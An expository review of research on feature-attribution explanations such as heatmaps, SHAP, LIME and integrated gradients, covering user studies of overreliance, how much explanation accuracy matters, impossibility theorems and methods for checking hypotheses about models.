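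Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies in support of their theory. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. None of these five explanations was an ordinary feature attribution. In the other 24 cases, the pair either did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, or did so without needing the explanation.

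This perfect split is weaker evidence than it appears, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so classifying an explanation as verifiable or not is partly a judgement call. Classifying explanations before an experiment would be a stronger test. Fok and Weld offer some predictions that could be tested this way, such as that drawing a route to one of three exits should not help people decide which exit is nearest, but drawing routes to all three should.

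Their argument applies only to decisions about individual cases. If a map shows that a classifier relies on snow, a user can't tell from it whether the animal in the photograph is a wolf, but a developer can see that the classifier has a problem. This fits Müller's finding that maps are most reliably useful for detecting bias.

### Hard to do, hard for the model or hard to check

A difficult task can be one that people do badly alone, one that the model often fails at, or one where people can't easily check an answer. These difficulties don't always occur together, and they affect what an explanation can do in different ways.

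An explanation can help more when people do a task badly on their own, but it won't necessarily improve their judgement. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, highlighted words helped mainly by making them accept more of the model's advice. The highlights didn't let them confirm whether a reviewer had really stayed at the hotel.

If the model often fails on a certain kind of input, people need a warning, which an attribution map may not give. Müller describes an experiment by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) in which maps made people agree with the model more when it was unsure and less when it was confident. A confidence score is a more direct warning that the model may be wrong.

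The cost of checking depends on the explanation as well as the task, as the comparison below illustrates.

| Task and explanation | Difficulty for people alone | Accuracy of the AI alone | Checking with the explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, drawn route | low | 80% | about as easy as solving the maze | no clear change in overreliance |
| Large maze, drawn route | high | 80% | quick | less overreliance |
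| Large maze, written directions | high | 80% | slow | no clear change in overreliance |
| Beer reviews, LIME highlights | low (82% correct) | 84% | requires reading the review | no gain in accuracy |
| Fake hotel reviews, heatmap | high (51% correct) | 87% | not possible | more advice accepted |
| Factory inspection, heatmap | not tested | 95.6% (balanced) | quick for a marked defect | fewer errors |

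The factory heatmap is the only feature attribution in the table that made checking quick, and only for confirming a defect. A worker who sees a defect at the marked spot can reject the product immediately, but if that spot looks fine, the product may still have a defect somewhere else.

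## How much the accuracy of the explanation matters

Several experiments found that the accuracy of a heatmap made little or no difference to how much it helped people. One would expect it to matter more, because a heatmap that marked the wrong part of a product would send a factory worker to look in the wrong place. Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, so the maps people see in practice probably vary in accuracy, and people usually have no way to check them.

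### Correctness and plausibility

An explanation is correct, or faithful, if it reflects what drove the model's prediction. It is plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, use a thought experiment to show that these properties are independent. Suppose an explanation of a system is both correct and plausible. If a system that works differently replaces the first one, the same explanation is still plausible but no longer correct.

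If a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves, an accurate map highlights the snow, even though this looks wrong to most people. A map that highlights the wolf's ears would look better but hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

Researchers sometimes confuse the two properties when evaluating attribution methods. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises papers that defend a method by showing that its heatmaps agree with human judgement. One paper compared heatmaps of the words "used to be my favorite" from a review. A person knows that "used to" makes this phrase negative, but the model may have reached its answer in another way, so agreement with people is evidence only of plausibility.

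### How researchers estimate correctness

A deletion test removes features from the input, starting with the highest score, and records the model's output after each removal. If the scores are correct, the output should fall quickly. With $x^{(k)}$ as the input without its $k$ highest-scoring features, a simple version of the test averages the outputs:

$$D = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr).$$

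A lower $D$ is better. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the highest-scoring features first, so a higher average is better.

In the "not bad" example, the Shapley values were +0.35 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", so the test removes "not" first. The output goes from 0.30 to −0.60 and then to 0, an average of −0.10. Removing "bad" first would give 0.30, −0.20 and 0, an average of 0.03. The first average is lower, so the test favours the Shapley values. But it would give the same result for any scores that rank "not" above "bad", because it depends only on their order.

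Developers still use these tests to rank new methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight methods for models that answer questions about images. On one set of correctly answered questions, the deletion scores ranged from 0.344 for the best method to 0.459 for the worst. These scores don't show whether a user would benefit from the better method. As Baer and colleagues note, the results also depend on how the software removes features, and different versions of the test can give conflicting results.

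One way to test an explanation's accuracy is to plant a known cause in the data and measure how much of it the explanation finds. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) labelled reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. A correct explanation should therefore give the articles nearly all the weight. The model's attention weights, used as an explanation, gave them 8.6%, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

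### Heatmaps that miss part of the true cause

Baer and colleagues tested how a heatmap's correctness affects people by using charts in which they had planted the cause of each classification. They drew each chart as a random line of 200 points, then added a 30-point-wide peak for Class A or valley for Class B. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the one that mattered. The researchers presented the class they had built into each chart as an AI's decision, though they used no actual AI.

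To make a heatmap less correct, they moved the highlighted region to the left or right:

```
True cause     ████████████████████
100% map       ▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒
85% map           ▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒
70% map              ▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒
55% map                 ▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒▒
```

All the maps had the same amount of noise and smoothing, so they looked equally convincing. Each of the 200 participants saw only one kind of map. After 20 practice charts and 20 test charts, the participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

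| Overlap with the true cause | People | Correct predictions | Standard deviation (points) | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. People with 70% maps did significantly worse than people with 85% or 100% maps. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The difference between 70% and 55% was not significant, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which the maps are no longer useful and further errors make no difference.

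The lack of a further drop below 70% is not surprising, however, because people with 70% maps were only 4.4 points above chance. The two earlier drops were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. A steady decline to chance would fit these averages about as well as a sudden loss of usefulness.

### Who learned the rule

Some participants learned to predict the AI and others did not, which the averages don't show. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test charts right, while many others stayed near chance. Someone guessing would score that high less than 1% of the time. With maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct maps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict well, instead of making everyone slightly worse.

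Even with fully correct maps, only 14 of the 51 participants named the right rule. Another 31 named something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and six reported no pattern or described only the heatmap. As with the maps of fox ears, participants could see where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak in the highlighted region meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting.

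People who fail to name the rule may still have learned something. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct maps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues suggest that some of the other 11 had learned to associate the shape under the highlight with a class without accurately understanding the rule, or could not put the rule into words. One short written answer isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

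Participants' sense that they understood the AI was a poor guide to whether the maps were correct. When the maps were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the maps were 70% or 55% correct, 40% and 37% still agreed, although they predicted the AI little better than by guessing. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with how accurately they predicted the AI when the maps were fully correct, but mostly did not correlate when the maps contained errors.

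### What the simulated AI leaves out

The simulated AI was always right and followed one simple rule, so a map that correctly showed what the AI relied on also showed what mattered for the task. Real models can rely on misleading patterns such as snow. A correct map of such a model highlights something people consider irrelevant, and the experiment can't show how they would respond to it.

Real attribution methods also make different errors. They may scatter their highlights or consistently favour certain features, whereas these maps were only shifted to one side. Nobody knows where real methods would fall on the scale from 55% to 100%, so the percentages can't be used to judge them. Because every participant saw a map, the experiment can't show whether the 70% maps were useless or misleading.

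Studies can test whether an uninformative map is worse than no map by comparing a group given uninformative (placebo) maps with a group given none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative maps made people worse at predicting an image classifier's output than having no maps. The evidence is mixed, because placebo maps did not lower accuracy in every one of the three experiments by Colin and colleagues, which made the same comparison.

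### Sound and faulty maps for guessing ages

When people could see the AI's prediction and judge the image for themselves, even obvious faults in a map made little difference. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Most participants saw the prediction of a neural network that was about as accurate as people. The saliency maps came from three sources:

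- Sound maps showed the network's own integrated gradients scores, mostly around the eyes and on wrinkles.
- Spurious maps came from a different network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- Random maps highlighted an area near the edge of the photograph and had nothing to do with the face.

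The predictions always came from the same network, so only the maps differed. The spurious maps resemble the thought experiment above because they explained one model but were shown with another model's predictions.

| What people saw | Average error (years) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | 9.4–10.5 |
| Prediction | 8.4 | 7.8–9.0 |
| Prediction and sound map | 8.0 | 7.5–8.5 |
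| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 | 8.0–9.1 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 8.1–9.2 |

Seeing the model's prediction reduced people's errors, but none of the maps made a further significant difference. Giving the AI a name and a picture worked as well as the accurate maps, with an average error of 8.0 years. The maps also had no significant effect on trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the prediction.

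As expected, errors were smallest with sound maps and largest with random maps. Chu and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of one year, and the errors with sound and random maps differed by 0.7 years, so map quality could still have a small effect.

People noticed some of the faults. One participant who saw random maps wrote that the AI "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages seemed mostly right. People still rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the sound ones.

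### Automatic scores and human performance

If the accuracy of an explanation matters to users, they should do better with attribution maps that get higher automatic scores. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* by asking 320 laypeople to judge whether the image classifier ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Half saw many kinds of objects and animals, and the other half saw breeds of dog. A third of the photographs contained tiny changes designed to fool the classifier.

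Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence. Some people also saw a saliency map, made by either Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw a placebo map, which marked the most noticeable object without using the classifier, or three similar photographs from the predicted category.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct, varied images | Correct, dog breeds |
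|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On the varied images, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map, even though one of them, the placebo, contained no information about the classifier. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation maps than with the placebo or no map.

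Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy on each correctly classified photograph with three automatic scores of how well its map matched a box people had drawn around the object. The simplest score is whether the map's brightest point lies inside the box. Another is the area the map and box share, divided by the total area they cover. For Grad-CAM on the varied images, the scores' correlations with human accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. In all other cases, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

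These weak correlations don't prove that correctness is irrelevant. A map that closely matches a box drawn around the object is plausible, but it is correct only if the classifier relied on the object. Also, only about two people viewed each combination of photograph and map, so the accuracy for a single photograph is very unreliable, which could hide a stronger relationship.

Automatic scores also predicted human performance poorly in the studies by Colin and colleagues and by Kares and colleagues. Baer and colleagues point out that methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as correctness, so such comparisons can't isolate the effect of correctness. Schuff and colleagues studied explanations that consist of selected sentences, comparing ten question-answering systems from a public leaderboard. The leaderboard scores, which mainly measure overlap with answers and evidence chosen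 by people, correlated poorly with users' ratings of quality.

### Maps designed to give away the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested how much people could gain from maps that were as informative as possible. The researchers recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience for two tasks. In one, participants chose which of two image classifiers was more likely to detect a train or bus correctly. The researchers had trained the worse classifier on mislabelled data, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's output.

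The researchers created "oracle" maps using simple rules. If a classifier detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular shape if there was none. If it detected neither, the map highlighted some other object in the first task and a random scatter of points in the second. Comparing the two classifiers' maps always revealed the right choice in the first task but gave only a strong hint in the second.

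Participants studied 32 examples before the test. Some saw maps only during this training, and others saw them during the test as well.

| Map | Choosing a classifier: maps in training only | Choosing a classifier: maps in test too | Effect of blurring: maps in training only | Effect of blurring: maps in test too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 58.3% |
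| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

People without maps were right 67.8% of the time when choosing a classifier and 56.9% of the time when predicting the effect of blurring. None of the maps made a significant difference after a correction for multiple comparisons. But with only about six people per group, the oracle maps would have needed to raise accuracy by roughly 18 points in the first task to reach significance, so the study can't rule out a substantial benefit.

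The experiment does show that an informative map can be hard to use. Participants could have answered every question about the two classifiers correctly by reading the oracle maps, but those who had them during the test still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. They interpreted the maps in widely different ways, and one thought a classifier was looking for "long horizontal smears". The oracle maps were ideal only as clues to the answer. They followed rules the researchers had made up and did not show what drove the classifiers' outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a perfectly correct explanation would help.

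The maps did affect what people noticed. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one classifier responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with one of the six people without maps. In the blurring task, however, five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring did not change the output when the classifier had found no bus or train, while only three of the 24 people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps mentioned this. The maps may have distracted them from a simple pattern in the outputs.

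### How good-looking explanations can do harm

An explanation that looks good can discourage people from checking the answer it supports. In the study of question answering by Pafla and colleagues, some of the highlights came from people who had answered the questions and marked the words that justified their answers. These highlights were plausible but could not be correct explanations of BERT, the language model in the study, because the people who made them knew nothing about how it worked. The machine-made maps marked mostly different words, with an overlap of only about 16–24% before the researchers limited the maps to 15 words.

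The 136 participants in the main experiment then judged whether each of eight answers was correct, believing that all the answers and explanations came from an AI. The table covers the groups with highlights and the matching group without highlights.

| Highlights | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| None | 79.2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Made by people | 71.9% |
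| Only the AI's answer | 71.7% |

Participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points higher for helpfulness than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, but they did not judge the answers more accurately with them. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Across the study, including the groups with written explanations, participants recognised 95% of the right answers but only 52% of the wrong ones.

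People who found the explanations more helpful tended to make less accurate judgements (r = −0.26), as did people who trusted the AI more. Pafla and colleagues suspect that the less helpful integrated gradients maps made people check the answers more carefully. Consistent with this, people took longer with those maps. But the correlations can't show what caused what.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) varied whether explanations were correct. Their participants, 83 experts and 53 non-experts, identified 12 birds, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right half the time. To explain the advice, the AI gave some participants a description of the bird and showed others the three most similar photographs from its training data, rather than feature attributions. The researchers counted a description as incorrect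 if it contained a factual error about the predicted species, and a set of photographs as incorrect if at least two of them showed other species.

Non-experts identified 49% of the birds with correct photographs and 37% with incorrect ones. With descriptions, the figures were 49% and 43%. Incorrect photographs lowered accuracy partly by making non-experts less willing to accept good advice.

Correct photographs made experts more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. In these cases, experts who were initially right kept their answer 57% of the time with incorrect photographs but only 29% of the time with correct ones. Three photographs of the same species made the AI's wrong answer look convincing, while a mixture of species gave experts a reason to doubt it. Correct descriptions did not have this effect.

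Morrison and colleagues called an explanation "correct" if it matched the predicted species. The software chose the photographs by the same measure of similarity in every case, so a mixture of species, which they classified as incorrect, may have accurately reflected how ambiguous the image was for the AI. Their result is strong evidence that consistent-looking explanations can mislead experts, but weaker evidence about explanations that misrepresent the model.

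Incorrect explanations can also continue to do harm after people stop using the AI. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025) reports an experiment with 160 people in which incorrect explanations reduced performance with the AI and left people with flawed ways of reasoning about the task. The explanations were texts about architectural styles, so it is unclear whether faulty heatmaps would have the same lasting effect.

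### Which differences in quality reach people

The clearest evidence that accuracy matters for attribution-style maps comes from large errors in a task that people could not do without the map. Participants in Baer and colleagues' study had no other way to tell which peak or valley mattered, and most of the benefit disappeared when the highlight missed 30% of the relevant part. Experiments with text and photographs also found that inaccurate explanations did harm, but they compared clearly right explanations with clearly wrong ones. None of these studies shows that people benefit from the small improvements in deletion scores that developers use to rank methods.

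An explanation's quality seems to matter less when people can answer without it. In the age and photograph tasks, they could judge the image themselves and see the AI's prediction. In the hotel review task, Guo and colleagues found that even random highlights improved decisions, because people gained mainly from accepting more of the AI's advice. People may also pay little attention to an explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to the study's initial assumption.

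Baer and colleagues propose separately varying whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct. This would test whether people notice that a model relies on bad evidence when a correct map shows it, and whether they miss it when the map is plausible but incorrect.

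## How a single visualization can mislead people about the model

A completely accurate chart can still leave someone with a false belief about a model, because very different models can produce the same chart.

### Two models, one chart

The two words interact in the sentiment model from the "not bad" example. A model that only adds up a fixed number for each word can produce the same bars.

| | Model in which the words interact | Additive model |
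|---|---|---|
| Output for "not" | −0.20 | +0.35 |
| Output for "bad" | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| Output for "not bad" | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Bar for "not" | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Bar for "bad" | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Someone who sees the two bars may expect that deleting a word subtracts its bar's value from the output. This is true of the additive model, which scores −0.05 without "not", but the first model scores −0.60. The mistake is worse with "bad". Based on the bars, the reader would expect deleting it to raise the output slightly, from 0.30 to 0.35. In the first model, the output instead falls to −0.20 and the prediction changes from positive to negative.

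These two are not special cases. If both models score the empty text 0 and $v$ is the output for a set of words, the chart establishes only two facts:

$$v(\text{not bad}) = 0.30, \qquad v(\text{not}) - v(\text{bad}) = 0.40.$$

Any model that satisfies both equations has the same bars. "Bad" alone could even score +0.50, if "not" alone scores +0.90. With longer texts, models that share the same bars can differ in more ways. A ten-word sentence has 1,023 possible selections of one or more words, each with its own output, and a heatmap summarises them all in ten numbers.

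### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects a whole family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over some comparison data. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. For such a model $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, the two properties together fix every score:

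$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\left[f_i(X_i)\right].$$

The score compares the function's value at the input with its average over the comparison data. It does not measure how the function's value would change if the feature changed a little. Suppose a feature has the value 5, the only comparison value is 0, and two models respond to the feature as follows.

| Value of the feature | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
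|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The feature has a score of +2.0 in both models. Raising the feature's value to 6 increases model A's output and reduces model B's. This is why the right answer in the house-price quiz was "You cannot tell".

The theorems need two further assumptions. First, the possible models must include functions made of joined straight lines, like model B, a condition neural networks easily meet. Second, the comparison data must include values outside the neighbourhood of the input being explained. A model can then behave in any way near the input, because its behaviour further away can offset the effect on the scores and keep them the same.

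The first theorem states that models with identical scores can behave completely differently near the input. The second concerns anyone who uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Let sensitivity be the chance of saying yes when the answer is yes, and specificity the chance of saying no when it is no. In the worst case,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

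A person who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already add up to 1. So no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

A theorem about all possible models doesn't show how often real ones cause trouble, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, in which SHAP and integrated gradients gave results close to random guessing. The theorems still allow attribution scores to be informative in some cases. If the model is known to be linear, the scores can reveal its response to a change, because that response is the same everywhere. A plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change. The theorems are also consistent with the experiments in which people predicted outputs from visible bars. Under completeness, a reader who knows the starting value can add the bars to it to get the output for that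 input.

The theorems don't cover LIME because it isn't complete under its usual settings. This doesn't guarantee that LIME does better, and people who studied LIME highlights rarely learned to predict the model's behavior.

### The method also shapes the picture

Different attribution methods can also produce very different pictures of the same model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for biases that come from the method itself. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless texts of 20 items, such as random sequences of full stops and commas. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn, and the models did no better than chance.

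The researchers applied six attribution methods to 1,000 test texts and noted where the highest score fell. They repeated this with ten training runs of each model. If a method favoured no position, each of the 20 positions would get the highest score equally often. The table shows how far each method was from this even spread for the full stops and commas, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
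|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With ModernBERT, plain gradients were strongly biased towards the start of the text. Unmultiplied integrated gradients spread the top scores more evenly over positions but tended to score full stops higher than commas. Someone who saw only one of these maps might conclude that the model relies on the start of the text, or on full stops, when it had learned nothing about either.

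The model may partly cause each method's preference for certain positions, because even a network that has learned nothing useful can respond more strongly to some positions than others. But the methods gave different results for the same trained models, so the models can't be the whole cause. Two standard correctness tests, which remove either the top-scoring item or everything else, gave results near zero for all six methods and did not reveal the bias of plain gradients.

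Kamp and colleagues then tested models on a task they could do almost perfectly, recognising texts about causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, and the researchers included all six possible orders, so a sentence's position should not have mattered. For BERT, the top scores were still slightly more common in the last sentence, especially in texts without any causal statement. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 with SHAP and only 0.01 with LIME.

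In the experiments with meaningless texts, the method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread of positions, for every combination of model and dataset. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an unusual explanation is more likely to be unreliable. But the pattern is partly arithmetic, because if five methods are close to an even spread, a sixth that is far from them must also be far from an even spread. On real tasks, where nobody knows the right answer, most methods could share the same bias.

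Two methods can also disagree when both are correct, because they compare the input with different things. For example, "not" scored +0.35 when the input was compared with an empty text and +0.90 when it was compared with "bad".

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

The person who chooses a chart to explain a model is often a data scientist, who might be expected to know the chart's limits. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP charts of gradient-boosted decision trees, and six used charts of a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up one curve per feature, so its charts show the model's actual parts.

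The researchers built six problems into the task. They gave participants credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing.

| Problem | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two features contained the same information about education | 3 |
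| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| The data came from 1994 | 10 |
| Twenty errors were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The questions pointed fairly directly to the last two problems, for example by asking whether the model would work on current data. On average, each person noticed one of the other four. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart correctly showed that the model favoured people aged 38, but the participant took this as a fact about income instead of a sign of a fault in the data.

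The repeated education feature could also mislead people because a model can split its reliance between two copies of the same information, which makes each copy look less important than education is.

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the real charts, so they did pay some attention to the content. But they did not rate the explanations as less reasonable or the model as less ready for use. One participant with a rearranged SHAP chart told a story about education, marriage and race that "makes actual sense".

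Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis in charts of single predictions, and more than half did not understand it at all. Some thought the scores were the model's predictions. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

Neither study had a group without charts, so neither shows that charts made people worse at finding faults. People might have missed even more problems with only a table of data. Participants may also have been willing to use the model because it was about 90% accurate, which some of them mentioned. The results do show that people can be confident in charts they can't explain, including the GAM charts, which don't have the ambiguity of the "not bad" example.

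Developers of image classifiers can make similar mistakes. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine learning practitioners a tool with many kinds of explanation and asked them to look for faults in a bird classifier. Two-thirds found faults, but some misread the explanations and identified the wrong fault. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already suspects.

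A single saliency map can easily lead a developer to assume that the classifier treats other images the same way. If a map of a woodpecker photograph highlights a cactus, it seems to confirm the suspicions of a developer who already suspects a background problem. The classifier might still identify most woodpeckers by their wings. In interviews before the tool was built, practitioners described a sounder approach of forming a hypothesis from one image and then checking it on others. Some wanted a summary of how often the classifier used a feature such as the cactus.

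### The rationalization trap

Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022), in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, offer a theory of how explanations of language models lead to false beliefs. People understand language by intuition, while a language model learns from patterns in text. When an explanation is incomplete or unexpected, people fill the gap with their own understanding of language and end up with a sensible story about the model that may be false. Belief bias works in much the same way. The paper sets out the possible outcomes as a decision tree:

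```
Is the explanation correct?
|
+- Yes. Does it match what the person expects?
|    |
|    +- Yes ---------------------> true understanding
|    |
|    +- No. Does the person change their mind?
|         |
|         +- Yes ----------------> true understanding
|         +- No -----------------> rationalization
|
+- No. Does the person believe it?
     |
     +- Yes ---------------------> rationalization
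     +- No ----------------------> no understanding,
                                   but no false belief
```

The upper half of the tree applies only if the explanation is also complete, that is, if it covers everything relevant about the model's behaviour. (Bilodeau and colleagues use the same word for scores that add up correctly, a much weaker requirement.) An incomplete explanation can lead to partial understanding, rationalization or no change, and Sevastjanova and El-Assady think most current explanations of language models are incomplete.

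For example, the scores in the "not bad" chart are correct Shapley values, and a reader may naturally explain them by saying that "not" turns a complaint into praise. The reader could give the same explanation for the additive model, but it would be false, because that model gives "not" the same positive score wherever it appears.

Sevastjanova and El-Assady call this argument a thought experiment and leave user studies to future work. The stories that people told about rearranged charts fit the theory, but nobody has measured how often people follow each of the paths it describes. People also have false beliefs about models without seeing any explanation, so a proper test would have to check whether the explanation made those beliefs worse or made people more confident in them.

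The tree is also hard to use as advice, because people who see a surprising explanation usually don't know whether it is correct. They should change their minds if it is and reject it if it isn't, so the same scepticism leads to rationalization in the first case and protects against it in the second. Sevastjanova and El-Assady suggest occasionally asking people questions to catch misunderstandings, and showing contrasting explanations. But to decide whether to accept an explanation, people also need some way to check it against the model.

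### Editing the input

The most direct check is to change the input and see how the model's prediction changes. Deleting "not" from "not bad" reveals the difference between the two models with identical bars.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach more generally. The user decides exactly what they want to know, for example whether small increases in a loan applicant's income would raise the chance of approval. Software then makes many such changes at random, runs the model on each one and counts how often the output rises. The theorems about attribution scores don't apply, because the answer comes from the model's outputs. The researchers prove that this method can answer such questions reliably with enough runs of the model, about 20,000 in one of their examples. That is easy with a small classifier but can take a lot of computation with a large language model.

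Rough answers need far fewer runs. If the changes are random, the standard error of the estimated share is at most

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{m}}$$

for $m$ runs, so 100 runs give a standard error of at most five percentage points. The larger number is useful when the behaviour in question is rare or the user wants a strong guarantee.

Edits have weaknesses too. Deleting words from a long sentence can produce text unlike the model's usual input, so its response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary sentences. An edit also tests only what someone thought to check, and people who edited hotel reviews and watched BERT's output change still did not become good at guessing its predictions. Interactive displays can make edits easier. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactivity x Explainability* that explanations of image models are often static, which can be challenging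 for users.

### Checking a hypothesis over many inputs

Looking at more inputs can also separate models that look the same on one. Suppose that the first sentiment model scores "good" at +0.60 and "not good" at −0.30, with "not" alone still at −0.20. The Shapley value of "not" in "not good" is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[-0.20 + (-0.30 - 0.60)\bigr] = -0.55.$$

The bar for "not" changes from +0.35 in one phrase to −0.55 in the other. In the additive model it stays at +0.35, so a reader needs the charts for both phrases to tell the two models apart.

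With hundreds of charts, people may remember the ones that fit their theory. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, therefore propose a procedure that replaces inspection by eye with a test:

1. Write the hypothesis in the form "if A, then B". For a model that judges whether a street scene is dangerous, A might be "the image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing", and B "at least 80% of the total attribution falls on the crossing".
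2. Compute an attribution for every image that meets condition A, and record which ones also meet condition B. The share that do is the hypothesis's validity.
3. Choose one image that meets both conditions as a reference, and measure how far every other explanation is from it. The distance should cover only what the hypothesis is about. If the crossing gets 40% of the attribution in one image and 10% in another, the distance is 0.3.
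4. Take the median distance. A small value means that the model's explanations are mostly alike in this respect, which the validity alone can't show, because it treats 81% and 100% as equal.
5. Test whether the distance distinguishes the images that meet condition B from those that don't. The measure is the AUC, the chance that a random image of the first kind is closer to the reference than a random image of the second kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
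6. Repeat with other reference images, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice.

Cinà and colleagues first tried this on invented data in which one feature raised or lowered the output depending on another, much as "not" can reverse the effect of another word in a sentence. They expected a certain feature to get a positive SHAP score whenever it was negative and the other feature was zero. The AUC was 0.99, but the median distance of 0.20 was higher than expected because a third, irrelevant feature had inflated the distances. Without that feature, the median fell to 0.09 and the AUC was still high at 0.92.

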